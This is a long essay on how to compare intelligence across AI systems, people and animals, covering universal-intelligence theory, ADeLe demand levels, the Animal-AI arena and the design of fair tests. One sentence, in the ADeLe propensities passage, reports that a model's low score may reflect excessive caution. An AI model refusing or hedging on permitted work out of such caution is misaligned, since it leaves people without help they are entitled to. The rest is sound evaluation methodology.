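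Legg and Hutter accepted that the choice of machine could change a ranking, but expected it to make little difference to highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. The third agent in the table behaves as they expected. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that nothing guarantees this. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run and that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. In an environment they imagined, AIXI's first move leads to no reward for ever, while any other first move leads to the maximum reward for ever. On a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999. Any program that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on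 some reference machine.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Even a short translation program can change the weights substantially, since ten extra bits are enough to divide the weight of every ordinary environment by 2^10, or 1,024. Universal intelligence therefore depends on a choice of machine that the theory does not determine, although it does not depend on which agents a tester has sampled.

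The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) wrote in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a test from the definition was "not straightforward". A tester has to use a sample of environments and replace K with something computable, such as the length of a compressed description.

### A test for people and a simple program

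In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified test of this kind to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. Each test had seven worlds of three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in a repeating pattern, Good leaving positive rewards and Evil negative ones. The player had 20 to 80 moves per world to work out which was which and collect as much reward as possible. The human players saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so they couldn't identify Evil by its appearance.

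On a scale from −1 to 1, where random play would average 0, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval from a lead of about 0.05 for the people to a lead of about 0.09 for the program. The researchers measured the complexity of each world by compressing the pattern of moves. The people and the program both scored lower in more complex worlds, with correlations of −0.26 for the people and −0.44 for the program, so the measure captured some of what made a world hard for each.

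Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough. They suspected that the choice of environments was to blame, because favouring short programs produces mostly simple patterns, and Good and Evil never reacted to the player. They wanted future tests to give more weight to social abilities and to knowledge that builds up over time. They also acknowledged that Q-learning had an advantage, because they had tried 400 combinations of settings on similar environments and used the best one.

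Their conclusion rests on what they already believed about people and Q-learning before the test. That belief is reasonable, since people can do many things that Q-learning can't. But if a test counts as general only when people score highest, it can't provide independent evidence that people are the most capable. The result does support the narrower claim that these people and this program were about equally good at exploiting short patterns within a few dozen moves.

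### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In 2019 Chollet, the designer of the ARC tests, argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. For two systems that reach the same level of skill on one task, a simplified version of his formula is

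efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

*Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the solution that the learner must work out beyond what the training examples show. *Prior knowledge* is the part the learner already has when training begins, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives during training. All three are shares of the shortest program that solves the task. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.6, a system with prior knowledge of 0.2 and experience of 0.1 has an efficiency of 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 2. A system with the same prior knowledge that needs experience of 0.4 has an efficiency of 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. The full measure averages over many tasks.

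These quantities are very hard to compare across a pretrained language model, a child and an animal. To measure DeepSeek-V3's prior knowledge of a puzzle, a tester would have to know how much its training text had helped, and one near-copy of the puzzle might help more than a million unrelated pages. A child has spent years handling objects, but nobody has recorded what those years taught her about the puzzle. Experimenters counted the trials that infant chimpanzees needed to learn matching, but those counts leave out the senses and habits that evolution had shaped over millions of years. Tokens, years and trials have no common unit, and Chollet's own unit relies on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general.

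The result also depends on where the tester starts measuring. If the tester treats a model's pretraining as prior knowledge, the formula includes only what the model retained, whereas treating it as experience includes everything relevant that the model read, even what it failed to learn. A wasteful learner therefore looks more efficient when its training counts as prior knowledge. Someone comparing a model with a child would have to decide whether the child's years at home count as prior knowledge or experience, and then treat the model's pretraining the same way.

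The ARC tests are designed to equalise prior knowledge instead of measuring it, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. Chollet's idea is easier to apply to new networks whose training was recorded. For example, Arora's recurrent models and transformer were trained on identical text, so the text can't explain differences in what they learned.

### Separating generality from capability

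In 2021 a group that included one of the designers of the Good and Evil test proposed a pair of measures that need only one test-taker and a difficulty for each task. They plot the share of tasks the system solves at each difficulty, *h*. *Capability* is the area under this curve. *Generality* depends on how fully the system solves the easy tasks before it succeeds at harder ones:

spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of solved tasks − capability))

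generality = 1 / spread

In the following invented example, three systems take tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. Each solves half of them.

| System | Capability | Average difficulty solved | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Unlimited |
| Solves 80% up to 5 and 20% above | 5 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Solves 50% at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |

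If the first system has solved a task, we know it can solve any easier one. We can't conclude the same when the third system solves a task, even though an average score would make all three look the same.

The group applied the measures to people, animals and AI systems. One test asked for missing letters in a series. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people, because they solved some hard series built on such steps and failed easy ones that followed other patterns. In an experiment where rats had to tell a new smell from up to 71 earlier ones, most rats had low generality, meaning that the number of smells they had to remember was a poor predictor of whether they would succeed.

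The rats' result could mean that their memory is erratic, or that the number of smells is a bad measure of how hard the task is for a rat. Generality can't distinguish these explanations, because it depends on the measure of difficulty. The group also compared 419 computer programs that sorted iris flowers into species. They measured a flower's difficulty in two ways: by how many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to another species, and by how many tests a decision tree applied before classifying it. The most general program was a type of decision tree by the first measure and a support vector machine by the second. The choice of difficulty measure can therefore change a ranking, as the choice of reference machine can.

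A high value also shows generality only over the tasks in the test. A system that solves every easy letter series and no hard ones has unlimited generality on letter series, even if it can't do anything else.

### ADeLe's demand levels

ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels, rates the difficulty of tasks using 18 rubrics, which are written scoring guides with examples. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduced it as a preprint in March 2025 and appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Eleven of the rubrics cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two, atypicality and volume, account for how unusual and how long a task is.

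Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Asking where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for reasoning about quantities. The volume rubric deals with tests that become harder only because they bundle easy problems together. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, a further value allows for guessing and is based on the number of answer options instead of a rubric.

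The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 rubrics and gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability in logical reasoning, for example, they plotted its success rate at each level of demand for logical reasoning. At each level, they counted only questions whose other demands were no higher than that level, so that questions that were hard for other reasons didn't distort the result. They then fitted a curve and defined the model's ability as the level where the curve crosses 50% success.

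Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions used to test natural-science knowledge, and its ability was measured at 4.3. Repeating each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times would push its average score below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same. A model's 18 abilities make up its *ability profile*. Larger models had higher abilities in knowledge, while models that reason before answering did better in logic, mathematics and understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested understanding other minds.

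Some ability scores were above 5, the highest level in the rubrics. The best models still solved many level-5 questions, so the data did not show where their success would fall to 50%. To make the curves fall, the researchers added an artificial data point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight. Scores above 5 therefore depend partly on that assumption. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models have appeared since the first version.

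### Predicting success on new tasks

If the demand levels capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which questions a model will get right. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each model using a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question instead of its ratings: a fine-tuned language model and one based on *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The table gives the average chance that a predictor rates a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

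| What the predictor had to judge | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand levels had little or no advantage on familiar tasks but a clear one on new benchmarks. The probabilities based on them were also closer to the actual success rates in all three conditions. The predictions still became less reliable on less familiar questions, especially for reasoning models. The figure for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That appears to be GPT-4o's 0.88, which is for familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct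 predictions.

Good predictions support the ratings, but they don't support every claim about the scales. The researchers say the abilities are on a ratio scale, which would make an ability of 4 twice an ability of 2. The predictions don't test this claim, because a decision tree uses only the order of the levels and would predict just as well if the levels 1, 2, 3 became 1, 10, 100. The results also don't show that there are 18 separate abilities, because a predictor that used only six of the values did about as well as the full one.

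Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extended the method to *propensities*, such as a model's tendency to take risks. More of an ability always helps, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. Suppose a model can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth $15 on average and is the best, but a very cautious model will take the $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500. Each question therefore has a lower and an upper limit, and the chance of success is proportional to

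1 / (1 + exp(−a(propensity − lower limit))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−a(upper limit − propensity)))

If the upper limit is infinite, the second part equals 1, and the formula becomes the ordinary item response model. A language model set the limits using rubrics from −3 to +3. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed the propensities of six model families in each direction. Propensities measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and adding abilities improved the predictions. A low score may therefore reflect a tendency such as excessive caution, as well as a lack of ability.

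### How independent ADeLe is of populations

ADeLe's developers call its abilities "non-populational", meaning that one model's results don't affect another's ability score. This is correct if the set of rated questions is fixed. Adding a sixteenth model would leave the first 15 profiles unchanged, whereas adding it to the Epoch index could change the other models' scores. But ADeLe's scales depend on people and language models in several ways.

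People wrote the rubrics, and some levels refer to people. Volume depends on how long a fully competent person would need to finish the task, much like METR's task lengths. Everyday knowledge means what most members of a society pick up in daily life. The questions came from existing benchmarks, mostly for language models, and their mix can affect the results. Some level-3 logic questions may require no other ability, while others also require several abilities at level 3. If a new battery contained more questions of the second kind, a model's measured logical ability could fall even though its reasoning had not changed.

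GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with the consensus of five human raters, with an average correlation of 0.86. This shows that the model applied the rubrics much as people did, but not that the levels match how hard the questions are for other systems. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and the demand levels predicted its results better than those of any other model. Its role as rater is probably not the reason, because the two predictors that did not use its ratings also did best on GPT-4o. A different rater might place questions at different levels, so profiles are comparable only if they come from the same ratings or from raters that have been checked against each other.

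The scales can still be useful. The metre is also a convention, and it works because its length is the same whatever is being measured. ADeLe needs a similar guarantee that level 3 places the same demand on every test-taker. The published profiles cover only language models, so testers would have to check for this property, called measurement invariance, before placing people on the same scales.

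### What each scale assumes and whether it can be used

| Scale | What sets the difficulty or weight | What it assumes | Use in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Length of the shortest program | There is a right reference machine | Only through approximations |
| Good and Evil test | Length of a compressed pattern | Finding short patterns reflects general ability | Short enough for people, but its designers found it too narrow |
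| Chollet's efficiency | Information in the shortest solution | Prior knowledge and experience can be measured | Rough comparisons of systems with recorded training |
| Capability and generality | Any chosen measure of difficulty | The measure suits every system compared | Easy to calculate, even for one system |
| ADeLe | Rubric levels | A level demands the same of every system | Available for text-based tests of language models |

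Universal intelligence and Chollet's efficiency rely least on human judgement, but nobody can calculate either exactly. ADeLe is practical because it uses judgements by people and a language model in place of an uncomputable quantity. The OECD's capability scales, published in 2025, rely on judgement even more. According to the ADeLe Team, experts assign AI systems to levels directly instead of deriving the levels from test results. That is simpler for policymakers, but it provides no success curve for checking the experts' ratings.

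ADeLe has an advantage over a single index for choosing between language models, because a buyer can compare a model's profile with the demands of a particular job. Comparing a language model with a crow would require tasks that both can attempt and a measure of difficulty that predicts failure in each. The Good and Evil test came closest to this for people and a program, since greater complexity lowered the scores of both. An experimenter could adapt it for crows by replacing the symbols with food, but would have to show that the crows wanted the food and could see where it was.

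## How to design a comparison that supports its conclusion

A test score supports a claim about ability only if other plausible explanations would predict a different score. Researchers have tried to meet this standard by giving children, reinforcement-learning programs and language models the same tasks in a virtual arena. Their results are useful partly because readers can easily see which conditions the researchers failed to match.

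### Children and programs in one arena

The Animal-AI Environment is a 3D simulation with realistic physics in which the player steers a ball around a square arena. The player gains points from green and yellow spheres, and loses points from red ones and as time passes. *The Animal-AI Environment* notes that similar platforms, such as DeepMind Lab and versions of Minecraft, do not directly target research on animal minds. The test set contains 300 tasks, almost all adapted from animal experiments, including mazes, detours around transparent walls and food that rolls out of sight. In a 2019 competition, developers could train their programs in the arena with its objects but did not see the tasks.

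*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 competition entries, most of which used deep reinforcement learning. It used 40 of these tasks, four from each of ten levels. On a scale where 1 means every available point, the children averaged 0.605 and the entries 0.341. The two groups did about equally well on the first two levels, which involved finding food and choosing between visible rewards, but the children did better on the other eight. On the level with obstacles, a randomly chosen entry had about a 3% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen child.

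The tasks were the same for both groups, but much else was not:

| | Children | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | Twice as long | Standard |
| Preparation | Two-minute video and unlimited practice rounds | Training in the arena, details unknown |
| Information about own speed | A display they had to read | Numbers fed in directly |
| Learning from one task to the next | Possible | Not possible |

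The extra time and the chance to learn favoured the children, but the speed data favoured the programs. That data may explain why the two best programs beat the average child on some tasks where the screen went dark at intervals. Nobody varied these conditions separately, so we can't tell how much of the gap they explain.

The selection of participants also affected the comparison. The researchers removed players that failed at basic navigation, which excluded 7 of 59 children but 24 of 54 programs and so raised the programs' average. However, another 48 children had started but not finished all 40 tasks, and those who finished may have been keener or better players.

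Comparisons within each group avoid some of these problems. The programs' scores on a simple navigation task changed sharply when the walls, floor and ceiling had unfamiliar colours, whereas the children coped well with these changes. A difference in time limits can't explain why colour affected the programs' scores, so the effect of colour is better evidence of a real weakness than the gap in average scores.

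Testing children also exposed a fault in the tasks. Children and programs both did badly when they had to use a hook to get a reward, although human infants can solve a physical version at about 42 weeks. The game had no pulling action, and the hook was so large that players couldn't see the whole scene. The children's results were related to their experience with joystick-controlled games, but not clearly to their age. If only programs had taken the test, researchers could easily have blamed their low scores on poor causal reasoning.

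### Language models in the same arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture of the arena and wrote a short script of moves, such as turning 90 degrees and then taking ten steps forward. The models solved some tasks on the first two levels and few of the harder ones. The children did better on every level, and the models never outscored the ten best competition entries.

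These models are now more than two years old, and their test conditions were worse than the children's. A model saw only one picture after each script, so if it turned 180 degrees, it could miss food it had passed halfway round. It could write at most 30 scripts per task and had no record of earlier tasks, because longer records cost too much. Models often lined up almost correctly with a reward and then missed it. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been harder than the reasoning the tasks were meant to test. These models couldn't do most of the tasks with these controls, but that is weak evidence that they lacked physical common sense.

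The researchers also tried adding a worked example to the prompt in place of the children's video. On levels 2 and 3, GPT-4o improved and Gemini got worse. Using the same prompt for every model would therefore have favored one of these two over the other.

### Seven steps and the proposals behind them

Comparative psychologists have remedies for most of these faults. They can be combined into a procedure of seven steps:

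| Step | Error it helps prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the systems it covers | Extending a result to systems or tasks that nobody tested | A narrower headline |
| List rival explanations of success and failure | Accepting the first explanation that fits | Expert time, and the list is never complete |
| Vary conditions separately for each system | Mistaking an unsuitable test for inability | Many more runs |
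| Add controls and transfer tests | Mistaking a shortcut for the ability | New test material, often in several rounds |
| Collect a matched human baseline | Comparing AI with imagined people | Recruiting and paying participants |
| Report an ability profile with uncertainty | Hiding opposite strengths, or noise, in one total | More tasks for each ability |
| Have an independent group repeat the work | Relying on one team's choices | Time, with little prestige in return |

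Several published proposals cover parts of this procedure. Mitchell's six principles are to watch for your own tendency to see human traits in other systems, test rival explanations with controls, vary the test items, investigate mechanisms, separate performance from competence, and study failures and negative results. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) lists five principles, which also include controls, varied items and the study of failures. The other two are to keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about mechanism, and to suit the test to the system.

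Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz propose a research programme in which AI systems join animals as subjects of comparative science. Researchers would check each experiment for two errors, crediting a subject with an ability it lacks and denying it one it has. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism by Design*, which discusses research on animals and people, Goto (2025) adds that researchers should test people under the same constraints as the animals and register competing predictions before the experiment.

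The proposals differ on what to believe while the evidence is inconclusive. Rane and colleagues recommend Morgan's canon, a rule in animal psychology against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one is enough. Goto would keep the richer explanation only if it predicts the data better after a penalty for complexity. Both rules put the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz warn equally against the opposite error of denying an ability that exists.

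Whether an AI evaluator should assume by default that an ability is present or absent depends on the decision being made. Someone checking whether a model could help attack a power grid should worry more about missing an ability, while someone buying bookkeeping software should worry more about crediting the software with one it lacks. Evaluators can choose the default in advance and state it along with the claim.

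Mitchell wants researchers to investigate how a system reaches its answers, whereas Rane and colleagues would let them describe behaviour first and label it "functional". For example, adult meerkats give young pups injured prey and do so less often as the pups grow. Biologists can call this functional teaching without knowing whether the adults are aware of what the pups know. Similarly, a model that passes tests about other people's beliefs would have a "functional" theory of mind. The label lets researchers make comparisons before anyone understands the mechanism, but readers may easily overlook the label.

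### Tests that separate rival explanations

The nineteenth-century naturalist George Romanes described a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle, pressing the latch with a paw and pushing against the doorpost with her hind legs. In a blog post for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Voudouris considers three possible explanations. If the cat understood the latch, she could probably open slightly different doors. If she had copied people, she would need someone to show her how a new door worked. If she had learned by trial and error, she would probably fail whenever the door changed. Giving her a different door might distinguish these explanations, whereas watching her open the same door again would not.

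Voudouris applies the same reasoning to a test in which a character sees a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Several language models correctly answered that the character would expect chocolate. But when the bag was transparent, models still gave that answer, although the character could see the popcorn. Their earlier success may have come from familiarity with this kind of story.

A control can remove one shortcut and create another. Brannon and Terrace tested whether macaques could judge the number of shapes in a picture. If all the shapes are the same size, more shapes cover more area, so a monkey could succeed by judging area. Keeping the total area constant makes the shapes smaller when there are more of them, so the monkey could judge by size instead. The experimenters therefore also used a set of pictures in which size varied almost at random. They used seven sets in total,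 each designed to rule out a different strategy.

Rane and colleagues tried this approach on *transitive inference*, which means concluding from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" that A is bigger than C. They gave GPT-4o increasingly unfamiliar versions:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple questions, such as A against C | 100% |
| Animals in their real order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
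| Animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Words learned in pairs through feedback | 40% |

The last version is a standard animal experiment. GPT-4o chose between two words and was told whether its choice was correct. Among seven words, A was always correct against B, B against C, and so on to F against G. After ten trials with each pair, the model had to choose between words it had not seen together, such as B and F. It chose correctly 40% of the time, roughly what guessing would produce. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability to make transitive inferences.

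The animal lists are good evidence that the model's reasoning depended partly on what it already knew, because the task stayed the same and only the order of the animals changed. The feedback result is harder to interpret because that version both removed the phrase "bigger than" and required the model to learn from trial and error. The feedback also didn't by itself imply that the words had an order. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper doesn't beat scissors.

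The study also had no human group. Goto reports that pigeons have passed a five-item version of this test, while adults who were largely unaware of the order performed at chance on its hardest pair, B against D. By the same reasoning, those adults would also lack a general ability to make transitive inferences. A useful next step would be to tell the model that the words have a hidden order and change nothing else. If its accuracy rose, the model could make the inference but had not applied it without that hint.

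### What a human baseline has to match

Goto describes several comparisons whose conclusions changed once researchers tested people properly. Young chimpanzees outperformed human adults at remembering where numbers had appeared on a screen, but people with enough practice matched or beat them. In another experiment, researchers had assumed that people would take advice from someone who had seen where a reward was hidden, but adults often followed a guesser instead when doing so led to more rewards. An animal that did the same might have seemed unable to understand what others know.

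Some AI benchmarks also assume that people would agree with their official answers. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine tests of social, moral and common-sense reasoning. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether statements were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. One statement was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art". The official answer was "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. They answered with sliders instead of choosing an option, which may account for some of the disagreement. Still, a model with a perfect score on such a test would not be answering as people do.

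Ying and colleagues distinguish *human-level* performance, meaning as many correct answers as people, from *human-like* performance, meaning similar answers, mistakes and doubts. To test whether a model is human-like, they want its answers compared with people's responses instead of the official answers. The correct answers to a mathematics test don't depend on what people say, but claiming that a model has reached human level still requires knowing how many of the questions people can solve.

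*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, says that evaluators who use a human baseline should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how they scored. They should also describe the test conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences from the AI's test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and provide another reference point, such as expert judgement.

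Publishing this information takes little effort, but it doesn't correct an unfair comparison. A reader of the Animal-AI study can learn that the children had twice as long and still not know how much the extra time helped them. Goto therefore wants people to take the test with the same instructions, view and means of responding as the animals.

Matching the test conditions for people and models can defeat the purpose of a comparison. To match a language model's conditions on an ARC puzzle, people would have to work from rows of digits. Their scores would help show whether the format was causing the difficulty, but would be a poor measure of how well people solve visual puzzles. People should see coloured grids if the claim is that a model solves puzzles better than they do, and digits if the claim is that it reasons better from the same information. Testing one group each way costs about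 twice as much but tests both claims.

### Equal totals, different strengths

The two best programs in the Animal-AI study, ironbar and Trrrrr, scored 0.490 and 0.488, and both ranked at the 22nd percentile of the children. Their results on individual levels were much less alike:

| Level | ironbar's percentile among children | Trrrrr's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Finding food | 97th | 46th |
| Familiar tasks with new colours or shapes | 1st | 18th |
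| Keeping track of hidden objects | 25th | 0th |

These programs have similar totals, but someone who needed one to find food would have good reason to prefer ironbar. However, each level had only four tasks, so the profile of scores by level is also uncertain. Two of the 40 tasks rewarded waiting. Trrrrr did well on one and ironbar on the other, so neither result is good evidence of a general ability to wait.

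The language models made 12 attempts on each level. If a model passed six of them, the 95% interval for its true success rate would run from about 25% to 75%. The uncertainty about new tasks is greater, because the 12 attempts were three tries at each of four tasks. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either side of 50% would take nearly 400 separate tasks for each ability. A detailed profile therefore requires many tasks, and evaluators with limited resources may do better to measure two or three abilities well.

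### What repetition found in the infant studies

The experiment in which infants seemed to prefer a helpful puppet shows why an independent group should repeat a study. The original researchers included controls, including one that tested whether infants simply preferred upward movement and found no clear preference. But they did not consider the climber's bounce at the top of the hill as a possible explanation.

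In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) tested whether infants preferred the helper puppet because it helped the climber or because they associated it with the climber's bouncing. The climber bounced only after being helped in one version, only after being hindered in another, and after both in a third. Infants who cared about helping should have chosen the helper in all three. Instead, the infants preferred whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing, and split evenly when both were.

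Kiley Hamlin, first author on the original study, replied in 2015 with *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*. Hamlin showed infants both groups' versions of the scene, along with new ones that tested whether the climber's gaze towards its goal mattered. The results suggested that it did, so Scarf's group may have changed more than the bouncing. A repeat study can introduce new contextual variables.

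A later attempt by Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, followed detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of the 32 infants chose the helper (95% interval about 34% to 66%). This is hard to reconcile with the original finding that the vast majority preferred the helper, but it is consistent with a modest preference. The infants were also older than those in the first study.

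The original laboratory and at least one independent group had repeated the finding, but several others had failed to, according to the project's description. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2024), which Hamlin co-authored, then reported a study across 37 laboratories that found no significant preference.

Even the 37-laboratory study did not settle whether infants judge helpful behaviour. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) found a preference for helpers when it used a scene with a ball instead of a hill and measured where infants looked instead of which puppet they reached for. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach, or the ball scene may produce a stronger effect. The 37-laboratory study is strong evidence against relying on the hill experiment, but weaker evidence that infants have no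 preference for helpers.

Running the same prompts again shows how much a model's answers vary by chance, but it would not reveal a fault like the bounce in the infant research. Finding one takes a second group with its own test items, which should also run the originals so that researchers can trace any disagreement. The infant research took 17 years to reach the large null result, but AI models are rarely available for that long, and companies can change them. Mecattaf and colleagues note that others can reproduce their results only if the companies leave the tested versions unaltered. Publishing the tasks, code and full answers at least lets others examine the old results and run the test on newer models. Mitchell says that AI conferences often dismiss repeat studies as "incremental", which gives researchers little reason to do them.

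### When to test the job itself

A company choosing between two systems to answer customers' letters should usually just give both a few hundred real letters and count the good replies. This trial tests each complete system on the mix of skills the job requires, and nobody has to agree on a definition of reasoning.

A trial is less informative if conditions later change. Voudouris uses the example of a self-driving car tested on roads with varying amounts of fog and numbers of bends. Suppose a car fails on 20% of foggy trips and never fails otherwise. If 5% of the test trips are foggy, it succeeds on 99% of all test trips. In a city where half the trips are foggy, it would succeed on only 90%. Separate estimates of how well the car handles fog and bends would reveal the problem, and could help predict what happens when a road has both.

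A company could get much of this benefit by recording the weather during its trial, without comparing the car's abilities with a human driver's. Tests of separate abilities are more useful when a realistic trial would be dangerous or the work doesn't exist yet. Even then, someone has to show that the scores predict success at the work. ADeLe's ability profiles predicted success less well on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks, so a representative trial should usually carry more weight than the scores when one is possible.

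### A plan for testing whether system A plans better than system B

Suppose we want to test the claim that A, a transformer language model, solves more new planning puzzles than B, a state-space language model, when each runs with its best settings. A planning puzzle requires working out the consequences of several actions before choosing the first. A positive result would apply to these two models, not to their architectures in general.

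In one set of puzzles, a courier has to carry a parcel through rooms with locked doors. In half of them, the route that looks shortest always works, while in the rest it uses up a key that the courier needs later. The descriptions and solutions are equally long in both halves, so the main difference is the need to look ahead. A program generates the puzzles and checks the answers. Two more sets, about timetables and stacking crates, follow the same pattern. All three sets include invented rules, which make it harder to succeed by remembering familiar puzzles.

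A might win because B forgot part of the description, misunderstood the rules or had too little time to reason. To check B's memory, the testers ask both models about facts in the description, such as which key opens a certain door. They use the plain puzzles to check whether each model can follow the rules and give a usable answer. To find suitable conditions, they try 12 combinations of settings for each model on 100 practice puzzles, varying whether the model reads the description once or twice, whether it sees the map again before each move, and which of three limits on reasoning applies. Before the main test, they fix each model's settings at its best combination.

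The main test has 300 puzzles of each kind in each set. Before it starts, the testers publish their criteria. In every set, the 95% interval for A's lead on the trap puzzles must lie entirely above 5 percentage points. The models must also score within 5 points of each other on the memory questions and the plain puzzles. Here are two possible results for the courier set:

| | Supports the claim: A, B | Leaves it undecided: A, B |
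|---|---|---|
| Questions about the description | 98%, 97% | 98%, 71% |
| Plain puzzles | 94%, 93% | 94%, 70% |
| Puzzles with a trap | 72%, 58% | 72%, 58% |

A leads by 14 points on the trap puzzles in both cases, with an interval of about 6 to 22 points. In the first case, the models remember the description and handle plain puzzles about equally well, so A's lead probably comes from looking ahead. Similar results on the other two sets would support the claim.

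In the second case, B has lost many of the facts it needs. A is still better at solving these puzzles, but that may be because it remembers more of the facts. The testers could rerun the test, repeating the relevant facts before each move. If B then caught up on both kinds of puzzle, its problem was probably memory. If it caught up only on the plain ones, the claim about planning would have much better support.

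The claim would also remain undecided if A led on the courier puzzles and B led on the timetable puzzles. The testers should then report the separate results instead of an average. A 4-point lead with an interval from −4 to 12 would be inconclusive too, and would not show that the models are equal. To conclude that the models differ by less than 5 points, the testers would need the whole interval to fall between −5 and 5. With success rates around 65%, that takes about 700 puzzles per model, even if the observed difference is zero.

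The plan requires 2,400 practice runs, 3,600 puzzle runs and 1,800 answers to memory questions (300 per set for each model). It needs no human baseline because the claim isn't about people. A second team, preferably one that expects B to win, should then write a fourth set of puzzles and repeat the test. If A's lead disappears on the new set, the claim should be limited to the kinds of puzzle on which A led.
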